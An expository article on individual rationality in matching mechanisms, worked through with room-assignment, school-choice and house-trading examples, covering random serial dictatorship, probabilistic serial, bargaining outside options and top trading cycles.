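# Individual rationality and disagreement points in matching mechanisms

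## What does individual rationality mean in a matching problem?

A matching mechanism is a rule that turns people's stated preferences into an assignment of objects to people, or of people to each other. Universities use such rules to assign dormitory rooms and school districts use them to assign school places, mostly without prices and often with a lottery to decide who goes first. A mechanism is individually rational (IR) if it leaves no participant worse off than if they had stayed out. Economists also call this requirement a participation constraint. With a lottery, "worse off" can mean several things, depending on when the participant makes the comparison and how much the designer knows about the participant's values.

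In one-sided matching, such as assigning people to rooms, only the people, called agents, have preferences. In two-sided matching, both sides have preferences, as when doctors rank hospitals and hospitals rank doctors, so both may have something to lose by taking part. The one-sided case is simpler, and a small example of it is enough to introduce most of the definitions.

### Three people and three rooms

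Ada, Ben and Cleo have to divide a loft, a garden room and a street room, one each. They value the rooms like this:

| | Loft | Garden | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Cleo | 9 | 10 | 0 |

An ordinal mechanism collects only the rankings, such as Ada's, which puts the loft first, then the street room, then the garden room. A cardinal mechanism also collects the numbers. A matching gives each person one room and each room to one person, so there are six possible matchings.

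The most common way to choose among them is random serial dictatorship (RSD). The organiser puts the agents in a random order, and each agent in turn takes their favourite of the rooms still free. If the order is Ada, Ben, Cleo, Ada takes the loft, Ben takes the garden room and Cleo gets the street room. In the other five orders, Cleo gets the garden room. Ben gets the loft in the three orders that put him ahead of Ada. In the three orders that put Ada ahead of Ben, she gets the loft, and Ben gets the garden room once and the street room twice.

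Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed a different procedure, probabilistic serial (PS). Aziz and Brandl (2022) describe it as a meal in which each room is one unit of probability. From time 0, everyone eats their favourite available room at the same speed, and when a room runs out, the people eating it move on to their next favourite. At time 1/2, Ada and Ben finish the loft, having eaten half each, and Cleo has eaten half the garden room. Ada then moves to the street room, while Ben joins Cleo in eating the garden room, which they finish at time 3/4. From then until time 1, all three eat the street room. Each person's probability of getting a room is the share of it they have eaten.

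| | RSD: loft | RSD: garden | RSD: street | PS: loft | PS: garden | PS: street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cleo | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Each person gets exactly one room and each room goes to exactly one person, so under either mechanism the three chances for each person, and for each room, sum to one. Mathematicians call such a table bistochastic. A person's expected utility is the sum of their values for the rooms, each weighted by their chance of getting that room. Ben's is 6.5 under RSD (10 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/6) and 7.25 under PS.

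RSD produces its table by drawing matchings, whereas PS produces only a table of chances. The organiser can't draw separately for each person, because Ada and Ben might both win the loft. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that every bistochastic table is a weighted average of matchings, with weights that sum to one. The organiser can therefore draw one of those matchings, using the weights as probabilities, and give each person exactly the chances in the PS table.

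The proof peels matchings off the table one at a time. Take any group of k people. Their rows add up to k, and all of that probability sits on rooms that someone in the group has a chance of getting. No room's column holds more than one, so there must be at least k such rooms. By Hall's theorem, a standard result on pairings, that condition is enough for a full matching that uses only cells with positive probability. Subtract that matching, weighted by its smallest cell, and at least one cell drops to zero. The remaining rows and columns still share a common sum, so the argument applies again until nothing is left. For the PS table the steps are short:

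- Ada street, Ben loft, Cleo garden, with weight 1/2;
- Ada loft, Ben garden, Cleo street, with weight 1/4;
- Ada loft, Ben street, Cleo garden, with weight 1/4.

*Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) derives the theorem as a special case of a broader result that also covers quotas. The broader result holds if the constraints can be split into two families so that any two constraints in the same family are either nested or disjoint. Here the rows form one family and the columns form the other.

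### Comparing lotteries

A mechanism that uses only rankings must compare lotteries without numerical utilities, usually by stochastic dominance (SD). One lottery dominates another for a given person if, for every k, it gives at least as high a chance of one of that person's k best objects. Ben's chance of the loft is 1/2 under both mechanisms, but his chance of the loft or the garden room is 3/4 under PS and only 2/3 under RSD. The PS lottery therefore dominates for Ben, while the reverse holds for Cleo.

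Dominance has an exact meaning in terms of utility. Write v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ vₙ for a person's values from best object to worst, and Fₖ for the chance of getting one of the k best. Expected utility then equals

vₙ + (v₁ − v₂)F₁ + (v₂ − v₃)F₂ + … + (vₙ₋₁ − vₙ)Fₙ₋₁.

None of the gaps in brackets is negative, so a lottery whose Fₖ is at least as high at every k is at least as good whatever the values are. If one Fₖ is lower, the comparison reverses for values that put nearly all their spread into the gap just below the k-th object. One lottery therefore dominates another exactly when it is at least as good under every set of values consistent with the ranking. Many pairs of lotteries are not comparable under this condition, and Aziz (2015), in *An Impossibility Result for Housing Markets with Fractional Endowments*, notes that the relation is incomplete for this reason.

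A standard goal of a designer is a Pareto efficient matching, which means that no other matching makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. For lotteries, Pareto efficiency has three versions of increasing strength.

A lottery is ex post efficient if every matching it can select is efficient. RSD meets this condition, and so does the PS lottery above, since its three matchings are all efficient. SD-efficiency, or ordinal efficiency, requires that no other table of chances be at least as good for everyone in the dominance sense and better for someone. *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* (Donthu, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four agents that is ex post efficient but not SD-efficient. A fair coin chooses between two efficient matchings. On heads, agent 1 gets object a and agent 2 gets d; on tails, agent 1 gets b and agent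 2 gets c. Agent 1 prefers c to a, and agent 2 prefers a to c, so before the toss both would gain by exchanging agent 1's half-chance of a for agent 2's half-chance of c. After the toss they cannot make this trade, because they never hold a and c at the same time.

Ex ante efficiency, the strongest version, depends on how much agents value each object as well as how they rank them. Suppose all three housemates had ranked the loft first, the garden room second and the street room last, with Ada valuing them at 12, 9 and 0 and the other two at 12, 3 and 0. RSD and PS would both give everyone a third of each room, for expected utilities of 7, 5 and 5. Giving Ada the garden room and tossing a coin to assign the other two rooms to Ben and Cleo would raise these to 9, 6 and 6. Because all three rankings are the same, a purely ordinal mechanism has no basis for choosing Ada for the garden room,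 but a cardinal mechanism does. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's cardinal pseudo-market, which Budish and colleagues extend, agents with equal budgets of artificial money buy probability shares at market-clearing prices.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting. RSD is strategy-proof because an agent's report affects neither their place in the order nor what the agents ahead of them take. It only determines what they get from what remains, and an honest ranking gets them their favorite. PS is not strategy-proof. If Cleo falsely ranks the loft first, all three housemates eat the loft until time 1/3, and Cleo ends with 1/3 of the loft, 1/2 of the garden room and 1/6 of the street room. At her values, that is worth 8, compared with 7.5 if she reports honestly. Her lie doesn't produce a dominating lottery, because her chance of the garden room falls from 3/4 to 1/2. She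 gains only because she values the loft almost as much as the garden room. Under PS with strict rankings, no lie ever yields a dominating lottery, and this weaker property is called weak strategy-proofness.

An outcome is envy-free if no agent prefers another's assignment or lottery to their own. Ben's RSD lottery is worth 6.5 to him, but he would value Cleo's at 7.5 because it gives him a 5/6 chance of a room he likes almost as much as the loft. Under PS, he values his own lottery at 7.25 and Cleo's at only 6.75, and no other values consistent with his ranking would make him envious. Envy-freeness based on rankings is more demanding than envy-freeness based on cardinal values, because it has to hold for every set of values consistent with the rankings. For efficiency, *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) notes that the cardinal version is stronger.

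*Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) shows that, for three agents, random serial dictatorship (RSD) is the only strategy-proof, ex post efficient mechanism that rules out strict envy between agents with the same preferences.

### The participation constraint

None of these properties mentions what happens to an agent who stays out. Individual rationality does. Let rᵢ be agent i's reservation utility, the utility of their outside option, which may be a room they already occupy, a flat elsewhere or a random draw. A mechanism is individually rational if

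uᵢ(assignment) ≥ rᵢ for every agent i.

Individual rationality is easy to satisfy on its own when the outside options are objects or shares that the agents bring with them. As Aziz points out, a mechanism that gives everyone back what they brought is both individually rational and strategy-proof. The condition becomes demanding only when the designer also wants efficiency.

When the assignment is random, the inequality doesn't specify whether uᵢ is an agent's expected value before the draw or the value of the assignment they receive. Suppose Ben could rent a studio across town that he values at 4. RSD offers him 6.5 in expectation, so he signs up. One time in three, he draws the street room, which is worth nothing to him, and would rather have the studio. The expected value is the relevant one if he has signed a binding lease. If he can still leave, he will, and the street room will stay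 empty.

There is a further source of uncertainty, which is what the other agents want. Mechanism design distinguishes three stages:

- **Ex ante**, an agent does not yet know even their own preferences and averages over everything.
- **Interim**, the agent knows their own preferences but not other people's.
- **Ex post**, everyone's preferences are known.

An outcome that is acceptable in every case is acceptable on average, so ex post IR implies interim IR, which in turn implies ex ante IR. The reverse implications do not hold. Say the studio is worth 7 to Ben, and he thinks Cleo is equally likely to rank the garden room first or to rank the loft first and the garden room second. If Cleo prefers the loft, RSD gives Ben the garden room half the time and the loft a third of the time, and his expected value is about 7.83. If she prefers the garden room, his expected value is 6.5. The average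 is about 7.17, so he joins. If he then learns that Cleo prefers the garden room, he regrets joining, even though no lots have been drawn yet.

Papers define the last stage, ex post, differently, which can mislead readers. *Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter that sets every outside option at 0, defines ex post IR for a randomised mechanism as non-negative expected utility once all preferences are known, so it still averages over the mechanism's coin toss. By that definition, RSD is ex post IR for Ben when the studio is worth 4. In work on random assignment, "ex post" normally means after the toss. Donthu and colleagues, for instance, call a rule ex post IR if its table of chances is a weighted average of matchings that are each individually rational, and by that definition RSD is not ex post IR for him.

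When each person receives one room, Ben's row of the table determines his risks, whichever lottery the organiser uses to implement the table. This is no longer true when people receive several objects. Budish and colleagues describe two agents who rank four objects the same way and each have an even chance of getting each object. One lottery gives one agent the two best objects and the other agent the two worst, while another always gives each agent one of the two best. Each agent's chance of getting any given object is the same under both lotteries, but an agent with a middling outside option could find the outcome of the second lottery acceptable after every draw and that of the first acceptable only half the time.

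Efficiency also depends on the stage at which welfare is measured. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency that differ in this stage and in whether they take incentives into account. They give an example of a rule that is efficient given the incentive constraints but that everyone might still vote to reject.

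### When the designer knows only rankings

An ordinal mechanism receives neither Ben's expected utility nor his reservation utility, so it cannot check whether the first exceeds the second, but it can check stochastic dominance. A mechanism is SD-individually rational (SD-IR) if each agent's lottery stochastically dominates their outside option. By the formula above, this means that each agent is at least as well off in expectation as with their outside option, for every set of values consistent with their ranking.

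Suppose Ben already lives in the garden room. Staying there guarantees him one of his top two rooms, the loft or the garden room, while RSD gives him one of them with probability only 2/3, so RSD violates SD-IR. Whether RSD also violates IR for his actual values depends on what those values are. With the values in the table it does, because the RSD lottery is worth 6.5 to him and the garden room is worth 9. If he valued the garden room at only 1, the lottery would be worth about 5.17 and he would prefer it to staying.

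When the outside option is a sure object, Donthu and colleagues find that SD-IR and ex post IR coincide. A lottery can dominate Ben's garden room only if it never gives him anything worse, so every possible draw is acceptable to him. The two conditions differ when the outside option is itself a lottery. If Ben's outside option is a uniform random draw of the three rooms, SD-IR requires at least a 1/3 chance of his favourite and at least a 2/3 chance of one of his top two. His RSD lottery gives him chances of 1/2 and 2/3, so it satisfies SD-IR even though he gets the street room a third of the time.

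### Why designers want it

One practical reason to require individual rationality is that people who expect to lose by taking part stay away, and the others lose the chance to trade with them. Abdülkadiroğlu and Sönmez (1999), in *House allocation with existing tenants*, observed that tenants who want to move often have to give up their current home before they get another, which discourages them from trying. Sönmez and Ünver, in *House Allocation with Existing Tenants*, describe this problem in undergraduate housing at Duke, Michigan and other American universities, where each existing tenant either keeps their room or gives it up and enters an RSD lottery with everybody else.

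In the example, Ben would keep the garden room, since 9 is better than 6.5. Ada and Cleo then draw lots, and whoever goes first takes the loft. Half the time Cleo gets it, and then she and Ben each want the other's room, but the procedure has no step at which they can swap. Ben would have taken part if the mechanism had guaranteed him a room at least as good as his current one.

This argument depends on participation being voluntary. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, gives the example of a mechanism that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet devised for funding public goods. The mechanism is fully efficient, but some people would rather not take part once they know their own preferences, so it is feasible only where participation is mandatory. A university could likewise require all its tenants to enter the lottery,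 and then none would stay out.

The other reason for wanting IR would still apply under such an order. Sönmez and Ünver assume that existing tenants are entitled to keep their houses while applying for others. On that view, a compulsory lottery that moves Ben from the garden room to the street room takes away something he had a right to, even if it raises the average.

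## Where does an agent's outside option come from?

In the three-room example, Ben's reservation utility was 9 if he already lived in the garden room and 4 if his only alternative was a studio across town. Some outside options exist whatever the organiser does, while others exist only because the organiser or the law creates them. This difference affects whether an option remains available when other people change their plans and whether the organiser can observe it.

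### What an agent can fall back on

The simplest outside option is to stay unmatched. A doctor who would rather spend a year on research than work at a certain hospital can leave that hospital off her list. But what "unmatched" means depends on local rules. In New Haven, Connecticut, the school district sends a child who gets no place in the kindergarten lottery to any school with spare seats, as Akbarpour, Kapor and colleagues (2022) explain in *Centralized School choice with unequal outside options*. That school may be one that hardly anyone wants.

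An agent's outside option may also be to keep what she already owns. *Fairness and Efficiency for Allocations with Participation Constraints* (Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, 2020) mentions houses and also time banks, whose members exchange work without money. A plumber who doesn't join a time bank keeps her hours for herself, so her reservation utility is the value of those hours to her.

A current post is similar, except that the holder can't sell it or pass it on. A teacher who applies for a transfer can fall back on her present job unless the rules make her resign first. Similarly, some elementary schools in New Haven run a pre-kindergarten class, and children in those classes can stay on without entering the lottery, so their parents can try for a better school without risking their child's current place.

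Private alternatives, such as a fee-paying school, lie outside the organiser's control. Akbarpour and colleagues also mention private housing, private-sector jobs and, for patients waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor, a relative willing to give one. Money often determines who has such an alternative, but family can matter too. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How School Choice Systems Create Unfair Advantages* reports that Winnie van Dijk, one of Akbarpour's co-authors, had been looking into whether people in Amsterdam who could live with their parents while waiting for public housing were more likely to get the best flats.

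Policy can also create an outside option. Echenique and colleagues note that a district might guarantee a certain level of utility to disadvantaged children, or a seat at the neighbourhood school. They distinguish such a guarantee from the priorities most districts use, because a priority doesn't ensure any particular outcome. Their example uses deferred acceptance, a common procedure for assigning school places. Each child applies to their favourite school, which provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone, and this continues until there are no more rejections.

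In the example, child 1 ranks three schools b, c, a, child 2 ranks them a, b, c, and child 3 ranks them a, c, b. Each school has one seat. Schools a and b give priority in the order 2, 3, 1, and school c in the order 3, 1, 2. Children 2 and 3 both apply to a, which keeps child 2. Child 3 then goes to c, and child 1 gets b, their first choice. If children 1 and 2 trade places in school a's order, child 1 rises from last to first there. School a then keeps child 3 and rejects child 2, who applies to b and displaces child 1. Child 1 ends up at c, worse off for having gained priority at a. If child 1 had owned a seat at b, they could not have lost it to a child with higher priority.

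Finally, there are problems in which everyone must be housed and no one has a prior claim. Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, argue that the fallback must then be a matching itself, since leaving someone homeless isn't allowed. Because all the agents have the same claim, they choose a matching uniformly at random. With n objects, the reservation utility of agent i is the plain average of their values,

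rᵢ = (vᵢ₁ + vᵢ₂ + … + vᵢₙ)/n.

A random draw gives Ada about 4.67 on average, and Ben and Cleo about 6.33 each. An agent can't get a random draw alone, as they could a flat or a job. The draw serves as a standard of equal treatment, and it describes what would happen without the mechanism only if the organiser would otherwise draw lots.

### One agent leaves, or the scheme collapses

"Not taking part" can mean that one agent leaves while the others carry on, or that the whole scheme falls through. Suppose the three housemates must all live in the house. If one refuses to take part, the other two could run RSD between themselves and leave the last room to the one who refused. Or the refusal could end the scheme, and the landlord would draw lots for all three rooms.

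If Ada refuses and the others carry on, Ben takes the loft, Cleo takes the garden room, and Ada gets the street room, which she values at 4. If Ben refuses, Ada and Cleo take the two rooms he likes. If Cleo refuses, her room depends on who picks first. If Ada picks before Ben, they take the loft and the garden room, and Cleo gets the street room. If Ben picks before Ada, they take the loft and the street room, and Cleo gets the garden room. On average, Cleo's room is worth 5 to her.

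| Expected utility | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three take part in RSD | 7 | 6.5 | 8.33 |
| One refuses and the others carry on | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| One refuses and the landlord draws lots | 4.67 | 6.33 | 6.33 |

RSD is individually rational by either standard, but other assignments can meet one and fail the other. Giving Ada the loft, Cleo the garden room and Ben the street room would leave Ben with a room worth nothing to him. He could do no better by refusing alone, so the assignment meets the first standard, but he would do far better on average in the random draw. Collapse is not always the better fallback, though. If Ada valued the street room at 9 instead of 4, she would get 9 by refusing alone and only 6.33 on average from the draw.

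The two readings differ here because the housemates' fallback is a share of the same rooms that the mechanism assigns. A tenant with a secure right to her room keeps it whether one person leaves or everyone does. A place at a fee-paying school is nearly as independent of what others do, although the school could fill up if the public system collapsed and every family applied there.

An agent's exit often helps those who stay, because it frees a place. Feigenbaum, Kanoria and colleagues (2017) note in *Dynamic Matching in School Choice* that in many centralised systems, students with better outside options vacate a significant fraction of the seats they were given. But Abebe and colleagues found matching problems in which, under the Nash bargaining solution, the departure of some agents lowers the utility of someone who remains. This solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over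 the disagreement point. They attribute the harm to the requirement that every agent receive exactly one object. So even a designer who cares only about the remaining agents has to consider the effects of exits.

### Disagreement points and outside options in bargaining

When only two people bargain, the scheme ends if one leaves, so these two readings coincide. Bargaining theory makes a different distinction, between the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the two get while they have not agreed, and their outside options, which are what each would get by walking away. During a strike, the disagreement point is what the workers live on and what the firm earns. A worker's outside option is the best job she could find at another firm.

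*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains the distinction with a model in which two players take turns proposing how to divide one unit of money. Each round of delay multiplies the money's value by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The proposer in any round gets a share x. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δx to them now, so the current proposer must offer exactly δx. The proposer therefore keeps x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 and the other player about 0.47. As the rounds become shorter, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches half and half.

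In this model, the players agree because delay lowers their payoffs. In the alternative that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky published in 1986, the players don't mind waiting, but after each refusal an outside event may end the talks for good. As the probability of this breakdown in each round shrinks towards zero, the agreement approaches the Nash bargaining solution, with the payoffs after a breakdown as the disagreement point. If the players agree because they are impatient, the right disagreement point is instead the payoffs they would get from bargaining forever without agreeing.

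With both pressures at work, the disagreement payoff lies in between. Let breakdowns arrive at rate λ, let player i discount the future at rate ρᵢ, and let a breakdown pay them bᵢ. If an endless impasse is worth 0, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that player i's disagreement payoff is

qᵢ = λbᵢ/(λ + ρᵢ).

This is close to bᵢ if a breakdown is likely long before impatience matters, and close to 0 if breakdowns are rare. The value of walking away does not appear in the formula.

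The outside option has a separate role. Suppose two players are bargaining over £100 in very short rounds, and either can quit after refusing an offer and collect a payoff elsewhere. Without an outside option, the second player would get about £50. If she could get £30 elsewhere, threatening to leave wouldn't help her, because the first player knows that leaving would make her worse off. If she could get £60 elsewhere, she would leave if offered less, so he offers her £60. He need not offer more, because refusing £60 would bring her nothing better.

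Under the outside option principle, an outside option affects the agreement only if it exceeds what its holder would have got by bargaining without it, in which case the holder gets exactly its value. If both players could do better elsewhere than by bargaining, they don't agree at all. Economists studying wages have often used the outside option as the disagreement point instead. Each player would then receive her outside option plus half of what is left after subtracting both players' options.

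| Second player's outside option | Her share if it is the disagreement point | Her share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £50 | £50 |
| £30 | £65 | £50 |
| £60 | £80 | £60 |

The principle depends on when a player can leave. In the model above, a player has to hear an offer before quitting, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that Shaked changed this rule in 1987 by letting players quit after the other side refused their offer, as a trader on the telephone might. A proposer could then threaten to hang up if the offer was refused. Shaked found several equilibria, and the threat was credible in only some of them.

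A matching mechanism usually has no offers and counter-offers, so the designer must decide how to use an agent's outside option. Individual rationality requires only that the agent get at least the value of that option. If Ben can rent a studio worth 4 to him, this doesn't change his lottery under random serial dictatorship (RSD) as long as he accepts whatever he draws. If the organiser instead used the Nash bargaining solution with the studio's value as Ben's disagreement payoff, a better studio could get him a better lottery even if he never moved into it.

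### How people bargain in experiments

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested whether an outside option too small to be worth taking still raises its holder's share when subjects bargain by alternating offers. It should if it acts as a disagreement payoff, but not if the outside option principle is right. The results favoured the principle.

Later results were less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the discount factor, the outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first, in combination. The data largely refuted the predictions, and outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to change in the predicted direction between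 conditions.

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) gave pairs of participants five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. The pairs could chat and make proposals as they liked instead of alternating offers. The 210 participants, in Paris and Tokyo, faced up to twelve situations that differed in how many eggs each side's hens laid, how heavily eggs were taxed and how many hens each side would get if they failed to agree.

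Pairs most often agreed to split the money equally. In five of the twelve situations, an equal split gave one side less than they would have got without an agreement, but a significant fraction of pairs still chose it. They rarely did so when someone would have lost 62% or more of their disagreement payoff. In the rest of the five, the loss was at most 44%. On average, the agreements were closest to a rule called "deal-me-out", which picks the individually rational outcome nearest to an equal split, while the Nash bargaining solution fitted poorly.

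This result fits the outside option principle, since deal-me-out gives the same answers as the last column of the table above, but the argument about empty threats doesn't explain it very well. The participants got the same payoff whether someone quit or the time ran out, so that payoff was both a disagreement payoff and an outside option. Navarro and Veszteg's explanation is that people prefer equal earnings when they can see what the other side gets. That preference may also have made the principle fit the 1989 experiment better, since the principle predicts a nearly equal split whenever the outside option is small.

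Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs instead of being given them. Subjects still responded to these payoffs less than the theory predicts, even though they had worked for them. This evidence is awkward for matching mechanisms because some people knowingly accept less than they could have had without a deal. A violation of individual rationality therefore doesn't always drive people away, at least when the loss is moderate and the outcome looks equal.

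### Unequal outside options in school choice

When some agents have a good outside option and others don't, the same rules can suit them very differently, even if the organiser ignores outside options. Akbarpour and colleagues show this by comparing deferred acceptance with the Boston mechanism, an older procedure for assigning school places. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first permanently admits children who listed it first. Any remaining seats go to children who listed it second, and so on. A family that lists a popular school first and fails to get in may find its second choice already full, so it can sometimes do better by lying about its preferences. Deferred acceptance without school priorities is strategy-proof, because a failed application doesn't hurt the child's chances at the next school.

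Their example has three schools, each with room for a quarter of the students, and a lottery breaks ties. All students rank the schools in the same order. Half of them have an outside option they rank below the best school but above the other two. The other half have no outside option and value the best school at 1, the middle one at v and the worst one at 0, with v between 1/2 and 1.

Under deferred acceptance everyone reports honestly and has a 1/4 chance of the best school. Under the Boston mechanism, the students with an outside option still list the best school first, since they have nothing to lose. The others face a choice. If everybody else is honest, a student who lists the middle school first is certain to get it, which is better than the honest payoff of 1/4 + v/2. But if too many do this, the middle school becomes crowded as well. Let p be the fraction of them who remain honest.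 An honest list then wins the best school with probability 1/(2(1 + p)), and a strategic list wins the middle school with probability 1/(2(1 − p)). The two lists are equally good when

1/(1 + p) = v/(1 − p), or p = (1 − v)/(1 + v).

With v = 0.6, one in four of them stays honest, and the chances are as follows.

| | Best school | Middle school | Worst school | Outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
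| Deferred acceptance, with outside option | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Deferred acceptance, without | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Boston, with outside option | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Boston, without | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

The students without an outside option avoid the best school to be safe, but end up competing with each other for seats at the middle one. Their expected utility falls from 0.55 to 0.40, and the seats they give up at the best school go to students who can take the risk because they have an outside option.

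Akbarpour and colleagues generalise half of this result. In their model, a student is sure to prefer a manipulable mechanism to a strategy-proof one exactly when that student has an outside option. Their proof relies on an assumption they call quite restrictive, that all students rank the schools the same way, and also assumes that schools have no priorities. The theorem does not imply that the other students always lose. In a second example, each school has room for a third of the students, the middle school is worth 0.9, and two thirds of the students have an outside option worth slightly less than 0.9. Under the Boston mechanism, the students with outside options try for the best school and the rest all get into the middle one, so everyone does better than under deferred acceptance.

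New Haven's switch from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance in 2019 provided a test. Researchers compared children who could stay on at their pre-kindergarten school with children who could not. Under the Boston mechanism, 52% of the lottery entrants who could stay on listed a high-scoring school first, compared with 34% of the others. Under deferred acceptance, about 32% of each group did. Before the switch, 37% of the entrants who could stay on got a place at a high-scoring school, compared with 27% of the others. That gap disappeared after the switch.

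The pattern matches the theory, but it comes from few children. Only 124 entrants could stay on in the Boston years and 80 in the two years after, because four in five families with that option never entered the lottery. The estimated change of 18 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, and controlling for sex, ethnicity and school zone barely changes the estimate. The outside option here was also public, and families who can pay for a private school probably differ from these in many ways. Under the theory they should behave the same way, but New Haven's data can't confirm it.

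The researchers could see who had a place to return to, but a school district usually can't see which parents could pay for private school. If a rule guaranteed each family an assignment at least as good as the alternative it claimed to have, it would reward exaggeration. Strategy-proof mechanisms avoid this problem because families don't have to report their alternatives. A family can list only the schools it prefers to its private alternative, and it has no reason to misstate its order of preference. Some families learn of a better alternative only after the assignment, however, and leave their seats empty. Feigenbaum and colleagues propose reassigning those seats in a second round of deferred acceptance, with a lottery order derived from the first round's.

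Strategy-proofness removes the advantage that outside options give to risk-takers, but efficiency can restore it. *School Segregation and Outside Options* (2025) finds that when students rank schools alike but differ in their outside options, ex ante efficient, weakly fair allocations assign students with better outside options to better schools. Akbarpour and colleagues' second example suggests why. Under deferred acceptance, students with an outside option take two thirds of the seats at the middle-ranked school, even though they barely prefer it to that option, while some students without one end up at the worst school. Both groups would gain if the students with an outside option gave up their seats at the middle-ranked school for a better chance at the best school.

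## Does protecting owners cost efficiency?

A house that someone already owns is the easiest outside option to respect, because the organiser knows who owns what and can always return it. But if everyone just gets their own house back, they miss the exchanges they would have welcomed. A better mechanism has to find those exchanges without giving anyone a house they like less than their own or a reason to lie about their preferences. In 1974 Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described a market where this is possible. Each person owns one house, needs one house and ranks all the houses without ties, and no money changes hands. The procedure is called top trading cycles (TTC), and Shapley and Scarf credited it to the mathematician David Gale.

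### Trading in cycles

Suppose four owners rank the houses like this:

| Owner | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Eve's | his own | Finn's | Gita's |
| Eve | Finn's | Gita's | her own | Dan's |
| Finn | Dan's | his own | Gita's | Eve's |
| Gita | Dan's | her own | Eve's | Finn's |

Everyone points to the owner of their favourite house, who may be themselves. Following the pointers eventually leads back to someone already passed, so there is always at least one cycle. Everyone in a cycle takes their favourite house and leaves. The others repeat the process with the remaining houses until nobody is left.

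Here Dan points to Eve, Eve to Finn and Finn to Dan, so these three trade and leave. Gita also points to Dan, but nobody points to her. In the second round only her house remains, so she keeps it.

No owner can end up with a house worse than their own. A house leaves the market only in a cycle that includes its owner, so Gita's house is available for as long as she is in the market. She always points to the best house available, which is therefore at least as good as her own, and she leaves with the house she is pointing to.

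The result is also Pareto efficient. People who leave in the first round have their favourite house, so they can't do better. People who leave in the second round have their favourite of the remaining houses, so they could do better only by taking a house from someone who left earlier, which would make that person worse off. The same holds in every later round.

No group of owners could do better than under TTC by withdrawing and trading their own houses among themselves. Economists call the set of assignments with this property the core, and individual rationality (IR) is the same condition for groups of one. Suppose a group withdraws and no member is to end up worse off. Any member who left in the first round of TTC must get the same favourite house again, so that house's owner must be in the group too, and so must everyone else in the cycle. The members of that cycle take all of its houses,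 leaving none of them for the rest of the group. The same reasoning applies to the second-round cycles and so on, so nobody gains. Roth and Postlewaite proved in 1977 that the TTC assignment is the only one in the core.

They also showed that a competitive market would produce the same outcome. In Sönmez's lecture slides, *Housing Markets & House Allocation*, the houses that leave in the last round cost 1, those that leave in the round before cost 2, and so on back to the first. Everyone can pay for their new house by selling their old one, since both left in the same round, and any house they would have preferred costs more. In the example, the first three houses cost 2 and Gita's costs 1, so she can't afford Dan's.

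TTC is also strategy-proof. Cycles that form without Gita depend only on the rankings of the people in them, so she can't stop those houses from leaving. A false ranking might let her leave earlier with some other house, but only if a chain of pointers already led from that house's owner to her. Under an honest ranking, the people in that chain would keep pointing the same way until she left, so the house would still be there when her turn came. Nor can a group help one of its members by lying together without hurting another. Bird offered a proof of this in 1984, but Sandholtz's dissertation, *Essays in Matching* (2026), gives a counterexample to one of its steps and a corrected proof, both worked out with Andrew Tai.

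### Why there is no alternative to TTC

Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that, with strict preferences, TTC is the only mechanism that is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. The four owners illustrate why. Dan, Finn and Gita will each accept only their favourite house or their own, while Eve will also accept Gita's. Only three assignments are therefore individually rational: everyone keeps their own house; Dan, Eve and Finn make the TTC trade; or Dan takes Eve's house, Eve takes Gita's and Gita takes Dan's, while Finn keeps his own.

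Both trades are efficient. Suppose a mechanism chose the one that includes Gita. Eve could then claim to prefer her own house to Gita's. That trade would no longer be individually rational by her stated ranking, and the only efficient assignment left would be the TTC trade, which gives her Finn's house, her real favourite. Eve would gain by lying, so the mechanism would not be strategy-proof.

Sönmez sketches the general proof, which extends Eve's move to everybody. Each person's ranking is changed so that their own house comes directly below the house TTC gives them. People in a first-round cycle will then accept only their favourite house or their own. If one of them keeps their own house, the person who wanted it must keep theirs too, and so on round the cycle. Either they all trade or none of them do, and efficiency requires the trade. People in later rounds then face the same choice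 among the remaining houses. Any efficient and individually rational mechanism must therefore choose the TTC assignment for the changed rankings.

The next step restores the true rankings one person at a time. Each person's true and rewritten rankings put the same houses above the TTC house. If restoring the true ranking got them a better house, someone whose real preferences matched the rewritten ranking would gain by submitting the restored one. If it got them a worse house, they would gain by submitting the rewritten ranking instead. Strategy-proofness rules out both cases, so the person keeps the TTC house, and the argument about cycles still determines what everyone else gets.

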